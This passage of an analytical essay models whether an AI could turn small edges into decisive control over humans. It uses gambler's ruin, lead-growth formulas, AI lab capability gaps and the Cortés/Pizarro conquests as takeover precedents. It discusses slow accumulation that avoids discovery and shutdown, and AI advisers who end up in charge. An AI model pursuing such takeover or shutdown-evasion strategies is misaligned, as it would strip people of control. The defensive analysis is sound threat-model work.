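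More investment doesn't always favour the defender. Suppose a ship fires one defensive missile at each incoming one and stops it 90% of the time. On average, one missile gets through if ten attack, and 100 get through if 1,000 attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fire enough missiles to stop them all, because its own missiles would get in each other's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a single round of conflict, so their results don't show what happens when an attacker retries or a defender learns. They expect the pattern to hold in longer conflicts but have not explored this in depth. Other writers doubt that the balance changes much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, relies partly on a graph of deaths in conflict that has no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths in conflict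 do not measure the balance. That seems right, since deaths also depend on how many wars people start.

Defenders can also do better by leaving fewer places to attack. In the invasion model, when both sides have three units and there are ten points, 1.2 units break through. If the defender reduces the border to five points, it has 0.6 units at each, and nothing breaks through. For people guarding against an AI, this could mean giving it fewer accounts, tools and network connections, so that the same number of monitors can watch all of them closely.

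## When an advantage becomes decisive

An AI would not control people just because it usually beat them in individual contests. It would also have to keep what it won and use it to win more, until nobody could take it back. The trading firm Virtu made money on almost every trading day for years without gaining that kind of control of the market.

### Ten units against ninety

In gambler's ruin, the simplest model of accumulation, two players bet one unit a round until one of them has everything. Suppose an AI starts with 10 of the 100 units in play and its opponents hold the other 90. The AI wins each round with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p.

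Let P(i) be the AI's chance of ending up with all 100 units when it holds i of them. One round later it holds either i + 1 or i − 1, so

P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1).

Since p + q = 1, this rearranges to

P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) × (P(i) − P(i − 1)).

Each extra unit therefore adds q/p times as much to the AI's chance as the unit before it did. An AI with nothing has no chance and an AI with all 100 units has already won, so the additions from 0 to 100 must sum to 1. Adding up the first i of them gives

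P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^100).

In a fair game, each unit a player holds adds the same amount to its chance of taking everything, so an AI with 10 of the 100 units has a 10% chance. If the AI wins 51% of rounds, its chance rises to 34%, and if it wins 55%, to 87%. If it wins only 49%, its chance falls below 1%. A small edge can therefore greatly improve the chances of a player who starts far behind, even if neither side can forecast anything beyond the next round.

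In the model, the bets are small, the opponents keep playing and the odds never change. The table gives the results for larger and smaller bets.

| Stake per round | AI wins 50% of rounds | AI wins 51% | AI wins 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 10% | 12% | 21% |
| 1 unit | 10% | 34% | 87% |
| 0.1 unit | 10% | 98% | practically certain |

With stakes of 10 units, one early loss ruins the AI, and most of its advantage disappears. Very small stakes make victory almost certain, but the game takes a long time. With a 51% chance of winning each round, the game lasts about 1,180 rounds on average with one-unit stakes and about 44,000 with stakes of a tenth of a unit. At one round a day, the first game would take about three years and the second about 120. At one round a minute, the longer game would take a month, so speed can make a cautious strategy practical.

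Real opponents can often stop playing. With a 51% chance of winning each round, the AI has a 60% chance of doubling its 10 units to 20. If its opponents then quit, they keep their remaining 80 units, however good the AI is. A company can similarly quit by cutting off an AI's access to the company's accounts. Some contests are harder to leave. A government, for example, can't stop defending its territory without losing it.

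The odds can also change during the game. Suppose the AI wins 55% of rounds until it first reaches 20 units, and from then on its opponents have learned enough to win half. Its chance of taking everything is 18%, compared with 87% if it had kept winning 55% of rounds. But winnings can improve the odds, for example by paying for more computers. If the AI wins 51% of rounds until it first reaches 20 units and 55% from then on, its chance is 59%, compared with 34% if it had stayed at 51%.

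### How a lead outgrows luck

The same point holds for a lead in technology or money, which grows without any formal bets. Suppose that the AI's lead grows by μ per period on average, and that independent random shocks with a standard deviation of σ push it up or down. By the square-root rule, the average lead after n periods is nμ and the shocks typically add up to σ√n. The two are equal when

n = (σ/μ)².

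If μ is 1 and σ is 10, that takes 100 periods. The AI is ahead 54% of the time after one period, 84% after 100 and 98% after 400. Doubling the growth rate cuts the time from 100 periods to 25.

An AI that starts behind also has to catch up. Suppose its opponents have nine times its resources, but its resources grow 10% a month faster than theirs, and luck typically changes the ratio between them by about 30% a month. After about ten months, the AI's average total gain exceeds the typical total effect of luck, but the AI needs about 23 months to draw level, so in this example the head start protects its opponents for longer than luck does.

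### What stops accumulation

The formula applies only if the lead keeps growing, and most leads eventually stop growing. The Kalshi developer used up the easy bets, and London's fastest trading firms can't win more than each race is worth. If the best opening is worth $1 million and each later one is worth 10% less than the one before, their total value will never exceed $10 million.

Imitation can also limit an advantage. Suppose the AI's lead again grows by 1 per period against shocks of 10, but rivals close 5% of the gap each period by copying what works. The average lead then levels off at 20, where the 5% lost to copying equals the 1 gained. Luck typically moves the lead by about 32 in either direction, so the AI is ahead only about 73% of the time, no matter how long the contest lasts. The average lead would exceed the typical swing from luck only if rivals closed less than about 2%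 of the gap per period.

Opponents can also combine their resources. Suppose an AI with 10 units faces nine opponents with 10 units each, and outcomes follow Tullock's formula with r = 5, so resources matter a lot. If the nine fight together, the AI's chance of winning is about one in 59,000. If it can fight them one at a time and take each loser's resources, its chance is 48%, and nearly all of its risk comes from the first fight. At r = 1, the AI has a 10% chance either way. Combining therefore protects defenders most when chance plays a small part.

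Defenders who control the rules can change them, as stock exchanges have done with speed bumps. Some people building AI want limits on how fast it improves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on how well their newly trained models predict text. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

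Finally, a single large loss can end the contest. If each period carries a 1% risk that people discover the AI and shut it down, the AI has a 37% chance of surviving the 100 periods it takes for its lead to outweigh the effects of chance. An AI whose lead grew twice as fast would need only 25 periods and would have a 78% chance of surviving them. A slow, cautious strategy is therefore safe only if each period carries very little risk of discovery.

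### Which AI the defenders have

Whether rivals can imitate an AI or combine against it depends partly on which AI systems they can use. Barak and Edelman assume that humans will have capable AI on their side. In late 2026 this was broadly true, but the best systems were not available to everyone.

The leading companies had models of similar strength. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. People who distrusted one company's AI could therefore check it with a similarly strong model from another company.

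Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a public proprietary model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported a wider gap of six to seven months in computer security. This is unfortunate for defenders, because many organisations might prefer to guard their networks with a model they can run and inspect themselves.

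These figures compare open models with public ones, but the companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic had released. Some may stay private because of the fears described in Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. Keeping a dangerous model private makes it harder to misuse, but it also leaves outside defenders with tools weaker than the model they might one day have to defend against.

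People inside the company can use the unreleased model too. But if that model is the one trying to take over, their strongest defence is a copy of the same model. They could instead use an older model that they trust more, though it would be less capable.

Equally capable models would not give both sides equal power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A company could therefore run far more copies of the same model than a user could, or let each copy think for much longer.

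### When progress speeds up

A three-month lag matters more when AI is improving quickly. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

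The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This suggests that Anthropic takes imitation seriously.

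If all developers speed up equally, nobody gains time on anyone else, but the same lag covers a larger difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete. Since closed models double that length every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks about

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If progress were twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 3. However, Mozilla also finds that open models have been doubling their task length faster than closed ones, every 3.9 months, which would shrink the gap if it continued.

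A developer would pull ahead if its AI sped up its own research more than its rivals' AI sped up theirs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Computing power also drives progress, so to double the overall pace, AI has to make the discovery of better training methods about two to three times as fast. Discovery depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making researchers k times as productive speeds up discovery only by √k, so researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally put the figure at about 12.

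The calculation depends on a very simple model, but it shows both how AI progress could speed itself up and what limits this. Better AI helps researchers work faster, so they build the next improvement sooner. μ in the lead formula would then rise over time, and the lead would exceed the effects of luck much sooner than (σ/μ)² implies. But a tenfold gain in research speed yields only about a twofold gain in overall progress, because experiments still need computers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

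An AI could use its developer's lead against people only if it took control of computers that the developer can still switch off. A long delay before outsiders get access would make this easier, because fewer people could study the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it in this way. Public release would give outsiders time to find the model's faults and use it for defence, but it would also give criminals access.

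### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Gambler's ruin doesn't account for growing by persuading other people to fight on your side. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from three sixteenth-century conquests that a small force can sometimes defeat much larger ones this way.

| Commander | European force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | about 500 men on landing in 1519 | captured the Aztec capital in 1521 |
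| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | captured the Inca capital in 1533 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | usually about 1,000 soldiers | held key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 |

None of the three started with much information. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire but knew little about its weapons or politics. He took its emperor hostage, then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and added the survivors to his own army. After a revolt drove him out of the capital, he recruited new allies and came back. Nobody could have planned that sequence. Afonso followed a more deliberate plan, which he helped draw up in 1506 and finished carrying out seven years later, but he too had to learn about local conflicts as he went. The conquests are good evidence that a very ambitious project can succeed without long-range forecasts if its leader can keep revising it.

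Kokotajlo attributes the victories to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He thinks the conquerors had more experience of this kind of campaign, since Pizarro, for example, could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefit as experience, but he has no direct evidence for this, and he says he is not a historian.

Readers objected that he underrated disease. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as weapons and strategy for the fall of the Aztec capital. An epidemic had also reached the Incas before Pizarro did, and it probably killed their emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Smallpox affected the two sides very differently because many Spaniards were immune, and a force can win through that kind of luck without being better at anything.

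Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived in Mexico only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, that it struck his local allies as well, and that Afonso succeeded without any epidemic. The reply is strongest for Afonso, but he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and Portuguese warships were better than almost anything else in the Indian Ocean. The effect of disease in Mexico and Peru is hard to measure. If disease removed 90% of the strength of an empire 10,000 times as strong as the invaders, the empire would still be 1,000 times as strong. However, an epidemic that kills commanders and stops farming may weaken an army by much more than the share of people it kills.

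Local allies also weaken the comparison. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards were roughly 1% of an army that may have been as large as its opponent's. Most of the people who defeated the empire were its neighbours and subjects, so it is misleading to say that 500 men defeated an empire of millions.

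Kokotajlo accepts this and thinks it makes an AI takeover more plausible. He imagines humans with AI advisers defeating other humans, rather than humans fighting robots. Afterwards, the advisers turn out to be in charge. Cortés's allies suffered something like this when the Spanish broke their treaties with them and took control of them too. People today might be more cautious, since they can read about Cortés and many already worry about AI. But the allies had good reasons to fight the Aztecs, and a government at war might also accept help from an AI it didn't fully trust.

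Choosing famous victories can also make conquest look easier than it was. If 60 small expeditions each had a 5% chance of success, we would expect three to succeed, and those are the ones people would remember. Kokotajlo answers that three such victories from one small region in one short period are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that there were few failures against large empires. He also predicted a third case before he found Afonso, which counts in his favour, but he was looking for a success and did not count the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that came to arrest Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

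One commenter asked why such takeovers are rare today, when many countries have serious internal conflicts. The reason may be that powerful states would punish the attempt. The Aztecs' enemies could join Cortés without fearing that a distant power would rescue the empire, whereas regional forces helped to defeat the recent coup attempt in Benin. The conquests make it hard to argue that a small force must fail because it can't see far ahead, but they are much weaker evidence of how often one would succeed against opponents who recognise the threat and combine in time.

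### Conditions for keeping the advantage

The table lists the conditions under which a relative advantage survives a shared forecast horizon. These conditions affect one another. For example, an AI with thousands of chances to make small gains may still fail if any one attempt could expose it, and defenders with equally good AI may still lose if they don't act together.

| Condition | Advantage survives | Advantage shrinks or disappears |
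|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Many small rounds, because luck averages out | One large round, where a 51% chance stays 51% |
| Type of noise | Common noise that affects both sides equally | Private noise much larger than the gap in skill |
| Type of plan | Revisable within the forecast horizon | Committed for much longer than the horizon |
| Type of task | Contests with room to improve on human performance | Tasks near the limit for everyone, or with a fixed standard the AI can't meet |
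| Cost of mistakes | Small losses that the AI can recover from | A single failure that leads to shutdown |
| Openings | New ones keep appearing, and gains help to win the next | The best ones run out, or rivals copy the method |
| Opponents | Divided, or unable to stop playing | United, and able to withdraw or change the rules |
| Access to AI | Defenders have weaker models or far less computing power | Defenders have equally capable AI that they can trust, and enough computers to run it |
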